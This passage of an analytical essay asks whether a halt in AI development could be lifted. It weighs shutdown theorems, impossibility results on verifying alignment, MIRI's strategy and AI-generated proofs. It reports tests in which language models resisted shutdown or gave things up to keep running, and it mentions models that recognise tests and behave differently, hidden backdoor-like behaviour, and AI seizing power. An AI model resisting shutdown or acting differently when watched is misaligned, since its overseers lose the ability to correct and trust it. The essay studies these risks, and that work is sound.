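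A test can refute a condition if the experimenters first specify which outcomes count as the same, as Cullen and colleagues did by stating the scores and probabilities. Confirming a condition is much harder, since the theorem requires it to hold in every relevant situation.

Four of the seven models, including Fable 5, each went through 3,000 tests in the developer conversations without resisting. Those tests came from only 50 conversations, and a model's behaviour at one point in a conversation is a good predictor of its behaviour at the next, so the tests were not independent. Fifty conversations without a failure show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of similar conversations would contain one. If the 3,000 tests had been independent, they would have shown with the same confidence that a model's failure rate was below about 0.1% per test. Models may also recognise a test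 and behave differently in it. Outside judges found the developer conversations much harder to recognise as tests than the benchmarks, so the results from those conversations are more convincing.

These figures also come from software work in which nothing terrible would happen if the model carried on. Thorstad raises the same objection when others use Schlatter and colleagues' study to predict catastrophe, and it applies equally to anyone reassured by a low failure rate. The swapping argument concerns a situation unlike any in training, and no test can give a system a real chance to take over.

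### Proofs about actual networks

One way to avoid assumptions about a network's preferences is to prove something about its weights. A network is a program, and if it is small enough, someone can prove a claim about its behavior by running it on every input.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained very small networks, built like language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower limits on how often the networks were right. If such a network reads four numbers, each from 0 to 63, it has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check every one. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is far too many. A proof about that model has to be shorter than the list of inputs, and it can be shorter only if it uses an explanation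 of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide one by working out which steps the network's weights carry out.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter guarantee. The main obstacle they found is that the explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and a proof has to use the worst case for whatever is left over. These small unexplained parts add up until the guarantee is of little use. Their networks had thousands of weights, while leading systems have hundreds of billions or more.

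The method therefore depends on progress towards complete explanations, and Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret despite recent advances. A partial explanation might still help people catch a model planning to resist shutdown, but a proof requires an account of everything the model could do, including behaviour it has not yet shown.

Learning theorists have proved a weaker property of much larger networks. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved informative limits on the prediction error of models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. Roughly, if engineers can compress a model to a size much smaller than its training text, it cannot have memorised all of that text, so it must predict similar new text nearly as well as the text it trained on.

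This theorem applies to a network that people use, and it doesn't assume that the network has preferences. But it limits only the average error on text like the training text. A model that behaved perfectly except when it saw one rare phrase would have almost the same average error as a model that always behaved well. The theorem also doesn't cover unfamiliar situations, where CoinRun networks go wrong and where Krakovna and Kramar place their agent. Gross and colleagues' method could in principle cover rare inputs because it examines the weights, but so far it has done so only for toy models.

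### A result that would close the gap

Two kinds of theorem would make the shutdown results apply to real systems. The first would show that a particular trained network meets the conditions of a shutdown theorem in every situation of a specified kind, except with some very small probability. The second would show that any network trained by a given method on a given kind of data will very probably meet those conditions. The second kind would be more useful during a halt, because it could cover networks that nobody has yet been allowed to build.

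In both cases, the specified situations would have to include some that were absent from training, such as a real opportunity to seize power. The shutdown theorem would also have to hold despite small errors. Nayebi's one-round result does, but only if the errors are tiny.

The more often the system acts, the smaller its chance of failure per decision must be. If it makes a million decisions a year that could each lead to disaster, and the committee from the earlier example accepts a total risk of 1%, that chance must be below one in a hundred million. To confirm this by testing, researchers would need about 300 million realistic trials without a failure, a hundred thousand times as many as each model faced in the developer conversations. Worst-case complexity results suggest that no practical method could prove such a bound for every possible network, but developers need a proof only for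 the network they intend to use, and they can choose its design.

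## Impossibility theorems and the case for never resuming

Some computer scientists argue that nobody will ever be able to verify that an advanced AI system is aligned. If they are right, a halt that lasts until somebody proves alignment will last for ever. The case for never resuming needs four premises:

1. Alignment is a property of what a program does.
2. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.
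3. Advanced AI is a program to which that result applies.
4. Nobody should build a system if nobody can verify that it is aligned.

The second premise is an undisputed theorem. The disagreement is mostly about what it implies for a particular system and whether safety requires proof at all.

### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program is a fact about its behavior, such as whether it ever prints the letter X, rather than about its text, such as its length. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

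*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. In the paper, a judge is a program that approves or rejects each output of an AI given the input, and an AI is aligned if the judge approves every output it ever produces. Alignment in this sense is a semantic property. It is non-trivial because a program that prints only approved statements has it and one that eventually prints a forbidden statement doesn't.

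Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Melo and colleagues compare the checker to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author can make the catalogue wrong by looking up the entry for their own book and doing the opposite.

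Anyone with a checker for harmful behavior could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, they would write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. A checker that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

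In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this two-step program to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy would have to predict harm first, so no algorithm can carry it out in every case. They apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input.

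### A proof about one program

A semantic property of a particular program can sometimes be proved completely. For example, a program might set a counter to ten, print "safe", subtract one from the counter and repeat until the counter reaches zero. The counter falls by one on every pass, so the program stops after ten passes and never prints anything but "safe". This proof doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a single method that works for all programs.

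*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, makes this objection. CSER points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Developers likewise need to verify only the system they intend to run.

Rice's theorem also requires that at least one program has the property. If no program could be aligned, it would be easy to decide whether a given program is aligned, because the answer would always be no. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue against resuming therefore has to accept that aligned programs exist. They may all be useless, like a program that stops at once, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are.

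Inspectors can also check a program's text instead of its behavior. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the text, and some of these properties guarantee good behavior. For example, Melo and colleagues describe a system in which a judge examines every output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. An inspector who confirms that nothing can bypass the judge has shown that the system is aligned by their definition, without having to understand the AI inside. They acknowledge that the difficulty is then in writing the judge.

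Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment more strictly than safety requires, as a strategy that stops harmful runs and lets all others proceed. A cautious gatekeeper could instead block every program it couldn't show to be harmless. This would block many harmless programs, but it wouldn't require solving the halting problem.

The remaining assumption is that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is less reassuring for agents that write and run their own code all day, but their operators can still guarantee that every run stops by limiting each one to an hour. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, which could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right that restrictions would make AI less useful,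 but that is a prediction about engineering that computability theory doesn't support.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable, but undecidability doesn't imply this. As CSER notes, a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

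### What the recent papers prove

Several recent papers apply such theorems to alignment. Besides the work of Melo and colleagues, they include Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), and Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Their definitions differ, and none rules out verification for every system.

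| Paper | What counts as aligned or safe | Main limit on verification | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | A judge approves every output | No algorithm decides this for every AI | Verifying systems that always stop, or building them from proved parts |
| Yao | No input leads to a harmful output | Checking this is very costly in the worst case | Verifying systems with limited abilities |
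| Agarwal | A score that depends on all inputs reaches a set level | No fast method is right about every system | Slow methods, limited sets of inputs, or statistical assurance |
| Gumbau Mezquita | The program computes one of a set of permitted functions | No algorithm decides this for every program | Verifying one fixed, finite system |

Agarwal argues that a verification method can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. A method is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time doesn't grow too steeply with the size of the system. Someone deciding whether to resume could most easily give up completeness. A sound method that rejected many aligned systems would be frustrating, but any system it approved would be aligned.

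One of Agarwal's two theorems also covers less than it appears to. Agarwal defines a verification method as one that receives the system itself, but the proof considers only methods that run the system on chosen inputs and look at the outputs. In Agarwal's example, a system has a single weight between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for any input above that weight and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if the weight is at most 0.05. Systems with weights of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those numbers, so tests with no inputs in that range cannot tell them apart. But an inspector who has the system can read the weight. The theorem is a good warning about testing from outside, but it doesn't address the effort and understanding needed to read a system with billions of weights.

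Agarwal illustrates the limits with a small trained network that has two inputs and 32 internal nodes. The network was supposed to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square region. A fast, sound checking method certified areas of up to 49% of the square but failed on larger ones. However, 32 nodes of this kind can divide a plane into at most

1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529

pieces, and the network's output is a simple linear function on each. A slower program could settle the question exactly by checking the corners of every piece. The failure was a limitation of one fast method, and larger networks would have to supply the evidence for a real barrier.

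Yao's paper mixes a standard result about the difficulty of verification with much bolder claims. One is that safe networks have zero volume among all possible networks, so training would never find one. The proof assumes that some small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This is false for a network that always outputs 0 when only outputs above 1 do harm. If its inputs are limited in size, small changes to the weights move the output only slightly, so all the neighbouring networks are safe too, and together they have a positive volume. Yao's own sample of 50,000 random policies included about 186 with less than a 1% chance of causing harm. Such policies are rare, but a training process that searches for them doesn't pick policies at random.

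Yao also presents an informal "enumeration paradox". People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behavior. To teach a network those rules safely, they would need examples that cover every case, and to produce those examples they would need the list. The argument assumes that networks learn nothing beyond the cases they have seen. The network that learned to add four-digit numbers is a counterexample, although nobody can be sure that a network will generalize as well about safety as about addition.

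Gumbau Mezquita considers systems that rewrite themselves, where an inspector who has verified the current version also wants to know whether the next one will be safe. The paper proves that, for certain kinds of update, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update would change its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can answer this question even for programs already known to be safe.

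That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose every update replaces the system with a program that never outputs anything, which the theorem assumes to be unsafe. All the theorem's conditions hold, but the inspector knows that every safe program will become unsafe. Some updates do make the question undecidable, but developers could accept only updates that come with a proof of safety, which a small program can check.

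The paper defines a general system as one that can modify itself freely, so it treats this kind of restriction as giving up generality. By that definition, an AI that could do every human job but never rewrote its own code would be narrow. The claim that no general AI can have a lasting safety certificate therefore depends partly on this definition. Governments could resume development of very capable systems while forbidding unapproved self-modification.

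### Finite networks and the cost of checking

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and running time. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models don't qualify, because they read a limited amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision. Each has a finite number of possible inputs and does a fixed amount of work to produce each token. Melo and colleagues point out that if a network's input is *L* bits long, someone could run it on all 2^*L* inputs and have the judge check every output. That works for toy networks, but a language model has far too many possible prompts to check.

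Agents are harder to check because they call a network repeatedly. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) warned in an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that such a loop may not be guaranteed to stop even if every call is, which can make alignment undecidable again. They propose making the agent stop after a set number of steps. Nayebi's check on modified agents likewise covers a fixed number of steps.

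For networks that always stop, the obstacle to verification is computing time. The most basic verification question is whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this question is NP-complete, repairing flaws in an earlier proof. Anyone given a dangerous input can confirm it quickly by running the network. But a fast way to find one in every network would also give fast solutions to a huge range of other problems, and nobody knows a fast method for those. They also showed that the question stays this hard even for networks with one internal layer and one output.

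The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. It computes "not *x*" as 1 − *x* and "*x* or *y* or *z*" as

1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. It then adds up the results. If the puzzle has 50 conditions, some input makes the network output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra nodes ensure that inputs between 0 and 1 don't spoil this.) A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

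The difficulty comes from the nodes that compute a maximum. Each one either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once these choices are fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. Ten such nodes allow at most 1,024 combinations, but 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is therefore tractable if the number of these nodes stays below a fixed limit. Exact verification tools still work poorly on large networks, but Agarwal considers them practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers.

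Language models use a design called the transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that, at each step, attends to exactly one position in the text. Even deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. This implies that no method can quickly verify every case, whereas the corresponding result for simple networks depends on an unproved conjecture.

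But the hard cases in the proof involve inputs far too long for any real model to read. Bergsträßer and colleagues build small transformers that can count to 2^(2^*N*), and the shortest input that such a transformer accepts can be about that long. For *N* = 10, this number has 309 digits, so no computer could store the input. A real model reads perhaps a million tokens at a time, so a dangerous input longer than that can do no harm. With such a limit, anyone given a dangerous prompt can again confirm that it is dangerous by running the model, so the question is no harder than an NP-complete problem.

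Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found a similar contrast in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. Satisfiability is undecidable for an idealised kind of transformer but becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed width, as in real computers. Some cases still require an extreme amount of computation.

For models with limited inputs, the barrier therefore depends on the conjecture that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe it, but Agarwal and Yao assume it without proof. If it were false, there would be a fast method of verifying every such network. Agarwal replies that the theorem about testing would still hold, but that theorem doesn't restrict an inspector who can read the weights. A government that made a halt permanent because of this barrier would be relying on a conjecture.

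Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that some networks are hard to verify. Yao answers that the worst case is what matters for advanced AI, because a powerful system searches for unusual situations to exploit, and a single failure could be fatal. This is a good reason to demand that a network behave safely on every input, but a much weaker reason to assume that it will be among the hardest to verify, since its developers can choose a design that makes verification easier. Training might still produce a hard-to-verify network by accident. Yao notes that a programmer can hide a harmful behavior behind a secret key, so that finding it is as hard as breaking a code, but nobody has shown that ordinary training hides behavior this way.

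### Technologies accepted without proof

The last premise is that nobody should build a system without proof that it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves raise the objection that people run billions of programs without such proof. Nobody can prove, for example, that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. They answer that people's confidence in ordinary programs may not extend to superintelligence, whose behavior is harder to predict.

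Yao also compares AI with aviation, which became very safe over a century partly by learning from fatal crashes. People could not learn from an accident that killed everyone, so Yao expects society to demand an error rate of no more than one in a billion. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still make an error about every 11.6 days. Yao counts each of these errors as a catastrophe, which is far too pessimistic for a system whose mistakes are mostly small, but the point about learning from accidents is sound.

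It justifies a very strict limit on risk, but not a demand for proof. The committee in the earlier example would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, and it could reach that figure with a combination of tests, safeguards and partial proofs. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. An error rate of one in a thousand is positive, and it could be low enough for this committee. Only someone who accepts no risk at all needs the last premise, and that person doesn't need Rice's theorem, because Fetzer had already argued that nobody can guarantee what a physical machine will do.

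PauseAI would make its ban permanent if alignment turned out to be unsolvable. That rule is reasonable for anyone who believes misaligned systems would be catastrophic, but none of these theorems shows that alignment is unsolvable. A developer might build an aligned system without being able to prove that it is aligned.

PauseAI's proposed ban would last until someone can guarantee safety, so it wouldn't need an impossibility theorem to continue. A proof that nobody can ever guarantee safety would mainly affect whether governments kept funding research and reviewing the ban. The ban also exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, so it would allow many of the limited systems that people may be able to verify.

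### Großmann's case against a single solution

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, rejects the idea that people could solve alignment once and then resume. He quotes MIRI's statement that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". In his view, alignment is an ongoing task that changes with its surroundings, and nobody can complete it by verifying a property of a model.

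One of his reasons is that what counts as aligned behavior changes over time. An AI might help a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless given current knowledge. The same help could be dangerous if a pathogen later appears that relies on a similar bond. People's values also change, and AI can change them, so a system may alter the standard by which people judge it.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* supports part of this argument by proving that, with enough objectives or agents, the effort needed to reach agreement becomes too large for any amount of computing power to overcome. The paper recommends agreeing on fewer objectives or ranking them, which favors a modest target such as corrigibility over "all human values".

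Großmann's other main reason is that a group of aligned systems may not itself be aligned. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, which tested models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a document of ethical principles. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but scored worse on ethics. He admits that none of the studies he cites first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they show only that training individual agents well may not be enough.

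He accepts that the complexity results concern the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He rightly thinks the worst case is the standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee in open-ended conditions. But a sensible decision to resume would require less, because it would cover particular systems in particular uses and the officials who made it could reverse it.

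His argument applies less well to narrow properties. Changing values have much less effect on whether an AI obeys a shutdown command from its authorised operator than on whether it acts as humanity would wish. A critic could add that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify the catastrophes in advance. That is a serious problem for any one-off approval, but a system that remained correctable would at least let people respond when they discovered a new danger.

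If Großmann is right, governments should treat resumption as a licence they keep under review. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to this than MIRI's slogan, since it calls for years of results and a monitored project. Großmann doesn't argue for waiting for ever, and he warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures society needs now, such as institutions that can cope with AI.

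### A theorem that could justify never resuming

To justify a permanent halt, a theorem would have to cover every system capable enough to be worth the risk, including designs nobody has thought of yet. It would also have to put a lower limit on the danger, for example by showing that any such system has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, however people design, test and supervise it. A committee that accepts at most a 1% chance could then stop looking for a safe way to resume.

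No existing theorem proves that every sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous, and such a theorem would be hard to produce. It would need mathematical definitions of capability and catastrophe, and a model of how AI systems affect the world. Anyone who doubts that such a model is accurate enough to certify an AI as safe has the same reason to doubt a proof that every AI is dangerous.

A more modest impossibility result could still prolong a halt. Suppose that developers want to resume because they can scan finished networks for hidden harmful behavior. The committee puts the risk at 20% without the scan and expects the scan to remove 96% of it, which leaves

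20% × 0.04 = 0.8%.

The committee is ready to approve lifting the halt when someone proves that no practical scan can find more than half of the hidden behaviors this kind of training produces. If the risk falls in proportion to the behaviors found, it is still at least 10%, so the committee keeps the halt in place until developers find another safeguard or train their networks differently.

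## Whether theory could deliver in time

None of the impossibility theorems rules out a proof about a system designed to be provable, so governments that began a halt would have to guess how long such a proof might take. The best evidence is the record of those who have already tried. MIRI, whose researchers wrote the most detailed plan for a halt, was also the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem. It has published several harsh assessments of the results.

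### MIRI's verdicts

MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations from 2013. Between 2017 and 2020, it worked mainly on new projects that involved much more engineering.

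In December 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was writing about that programme, although opponents of a halt have cited his statement as evidence against theoretical research in general. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size over the next two years but did not try to expand it.

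The 2024 update is broader and more pessimistic. MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI also complained that most researchers were working on side issues or assuming the hard part away, and that everyone, including MIRI, had achieved little compared with what was needed.

MIRI's pessimism about technical alignment work is about whether it can succeed before general AI arrives. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that general AI would arrive in nine years. The update that reported the poll also describes growing pessimism that technical work will produce results in time if policy fails to buy the field more time. It doesn't estimate what researchers could do in a halt of thirty years. MIRI's current account of itself also describes alignment as not on track to be solved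 before the leading companies succeed. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, which leaves open how far that understanding could improve.

MIRI's 2024 decision to part with its agent foundations team is worse news for theory. Its leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with separate funds, but decided a complete break made the most sense. One staff member explained that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to go on supporting it, though he thought it did more good than harm. A puzzled supporter pointed out that a halt is only useful if somebody uses the time. MIRI still sponsors some alignment research, but people who knew this team's work well and wanted a halt chose to stop funding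 it. Several former members sought money through a new network, which raised relatively little.

### Smarter people first

Soares and Yudkowsky have a more radical reason for doubting that theorists can deliver. According to MIRI, they think people with today's mental abilities shouldn't be working on the technical problem. They would first make people smarter, for example by copying human brains into software, and then have those people work out alignment.

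If they are right, no useful theorem will arrive for decades. Nobody can yet copy a human brain, and children born from embryos selected for intelligence today are unlikely to publish proofs before the late 2040s. The plan also shifts part of the problem from AI to people. Enhanced people might not have everyone else's interests at heart, since people often look down on those they consider less intelligent. Officials of ordinary intelligence would also still have to judge whether the enhanced researchers had chosen the right definitions.

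### The dissenters

Some of MIRI's staff disagreed with its change of direction. In a note to the 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's real advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted it to develop theoretical frameworks and work out how regulators could use measurements to set safety standards. Such work would be useful in a halt even if it never produced a major theorem, because officials would need some standards to decide whether to resume development.

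A commenter on the update thought that researchers might solve technical alignment, or at least clear up much of the confusion about it, within ten years. On this view, alignment looks hopeless only because people are using the wrong concepts, as physicists were before special relativity. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, and even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the theory's key ideas, never gave up the old notions of space and time. When Einstein abandoned those notions, the subject changed almost immediately.

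The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that the problem is equally likely to be hopeless or solvable, and that if it is solvable, each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success. After fifteen independent failures, the chance that it is solvable falls to

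0.8¹⁵/(1 + 0.8¹⁵) = 3.4%.

But if all fifteen people were really trying the same approach, they have had only one failure between them, and the chance is still

0.8/(1 + 0.8) = 44%.

The commenter is right that the record so far is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless, but the historical examples are less convincing as a guide to how quickly theory can progress. They are all famous successes, and Darwin, who also succeeded, worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it. Physicists could also check relativity against measurements, whereas no measurement can show that a definition of corrigibility is the right one.

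In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee defended the agent foundations team more directly. Speaking personally, he called its work an obvious success for its time and wrote that many of its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. He thought the later research push had been a good bet but had produced essentially nothing. His claim about the team's influence is fair, since the shutdown problem itself came out of MIRI, but a decision to resume would require much more than influence on a discussion.

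### What theorists now promise

Resolution is a non-profit founded in 2026 by researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. Its founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. They write that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the most advanced systems. Ideally, people would prove an approach safe before building superintelligence, but the founders expect to settle for much less.

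One of their aims is an asymptotic guarantee, which shows that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low if there is enough training. Suppose that after *n* training examples the chance is at most

1,000/√*n*.

The bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until *n* passes a million. It reaches 1% at ten billion examples. If the theorem didn't specify the 1,000, developers would know that some amount of training was enough but not how much.

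Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for some simpler learning methods. Resolution plans to prove them under certain assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, even if they never hold exactly. These theorists hope to become confident that the guarantees apply by combining theory with experiments, since they do not expect to prove it. They would follow several lines of research at once because no single line is very likely to work.

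Money for this kind of work is no longer scarce. Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, a job-board profile, puts the organisation's initial funding at $160 million. Its founders hope to apply some of the deeper ideas from agent foundations, which have mostly not been tried on real systems, to existing language models.

### How long the halt would have to last

A halt gives theorists more time only while it lasts, and under the draft treaty either superpower could leave on twelve months' notice. Suppose that every year there is a fixed chance *t* that someone produces a theorem good enough to settle the decision to resume, and a fixed chance *c* that the halt collapses. The chance that the theorem arrives no later than the year of the collapse is

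*t*/(*t* + *c* − *tc*).

| Yearly chance of the theorem | Halt has a 1% yearly chance of collapse | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 3% | 76% | 38% | 24% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |

If theorists have a 3% chance of proving the theorem each year, reducing the treaty's yearly risk of collapse from 5% to 1% doubles their chance of proving it in time. Faster research would have to raise the yearly chance of a proof to about 13% to have the same effect. Under these assumptions, someone who puts their hopes in theory should care a great deal about enforcing the treaty.

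The yearly chance is unlikely to be constant. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, it might be close to zero for the first 25 years. A halt with a 5% yearly risk of collapse has a 28% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 1% risk has a 78% chance.

### Would a halt bring stagnation?

Opponents of a halt argue that theorists would waste the time. They say people rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so alignment depends on testing ideas on real systems and correcting them. They regard the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental trial of a halt. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they did theoretical work, argued about philosophy on internet forums and ran toy experiments. Opponents think this did little to help anyone align powerful AI and may have done harm by persuading people that AI systems would rigidly maximise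 some utility function. They expect that during a halt, plausible but false ideas would again become orthodoxy because no new evidence could refute them.

Part of this charge is true. Turner regrets the thousands of hours people spent on his power-seeking theorems, and today's models don't behave much like agents with one settled preference. But the early years are a poor test of what theory can do in a halt, because the field was tiny and had no capable models. The opponents first made this argument in 2023, when a halt would have left researchers with nothing better than GPT-4. Amodei thinks current models are capable enough to make an extra year or two of study valuable. Theorists can also test their ideas on these models. Cullen and colleagues did this and found that models trained with Thornley's method still gave something up to keep running.

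The argument becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts, because researchers will eventually have learned most of what they can from existing models. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more capable models. A theorist in the twentieth year of a halt might again be working without useful evidence.

Better chips would add to the difficulty. If the amount of computing a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. A halt that restricted training but not chip design would let this growth continue. If governments then lifted every restriction at once, developers could quickly train systems far more powerful than any researchers had studied, and evidence that a theorem applied to the old systems might not carry over to the new ones. Lifting the restrictions in small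 steps would reduce this danger, which is another reason for the monitored project that Scher and colleagues want.

### AI systems that prove theorems

The best reason to expect more from theory than its record suggests is that AI systems can now prove major theorems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, comparing the event to the chess computer Deep Blue's match with Garry Kasparov.

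More results followed in November. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) lists three in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, in order of how well people have "digested" them. Levent Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy help from AI, wrote a readable proof that an idealised fluid without friction can develop a singularity in finite time. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, but their paper still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. That proof is enormous and exists only as Lean code, and mathematicians are still working out its strategy.

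Existing models would stay in use under the draft treaty, so theorists could still use them during a halt that began now. A mathematician who had chosen a definition of corrigibility and a class of agents could ask an AI whether any agent in the class meets the definition, and might have a proof or a counterexample far sooner than researchers could have in 2015.

A proof that nobody understands would not give engineers everything they need. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might settle it without leading to further advances. Weather forecasters did not need the answer, but mathematicians had hoped that searching for it would help the field progress. For a decision to resume AI development, a shutdown theorem would be valuable in itself. But its assumptions would hold only roughly for a real network, so engineers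 would have to know how badly the conclusion fails when an assumption is slightly wrong. They usually learn this from the argument, and it is hard to learn from millions of lines of code that nobody understands.

### Why definitions are harder

When an AI system searches for a proof, a checker can reliably accept or reject each attempt. A million failures therefore use little more than electricity, but no such checker exists for definitions.

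Cryptography has an example of a good proof about the wrong definition. In 1979, Michael Rabin described a way of encrypting a number by squaring it, dividing by a large public number and keeping the remainder. If the public number is 77, the message 10 becomes 23, because 100 is 77 + 23. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover messages from their encrypted forms can also find the prime factors of the public number. Factoring 77 is easy, but nobody knew a practical way to factor very large numbers. If "secure" means that an eavesdropper cannot work out the message from its encrypted form, the scheme is secure as long as factoring is hard.

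If the eavesdropper already knows that the message is either 10 or 12, they can square both and take the remainders, which are 23 and 67. If they see 23, they know the message was 10. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it doesn't protect the message. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition. Even if an eavesdropper knows that the message is one of two, they must not be able to identify it noticeably better than by guessing. No public-key scheme that always encrypts a message the same way can meet this definition, so Goldwasser and Micali designed one that adds randomness.

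Alignment theory has no such definition yet. Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for corrigibility in 2015, and later researchers have dropped some and replaced others. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They think today's models clearly lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They are not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the models are trying to help.

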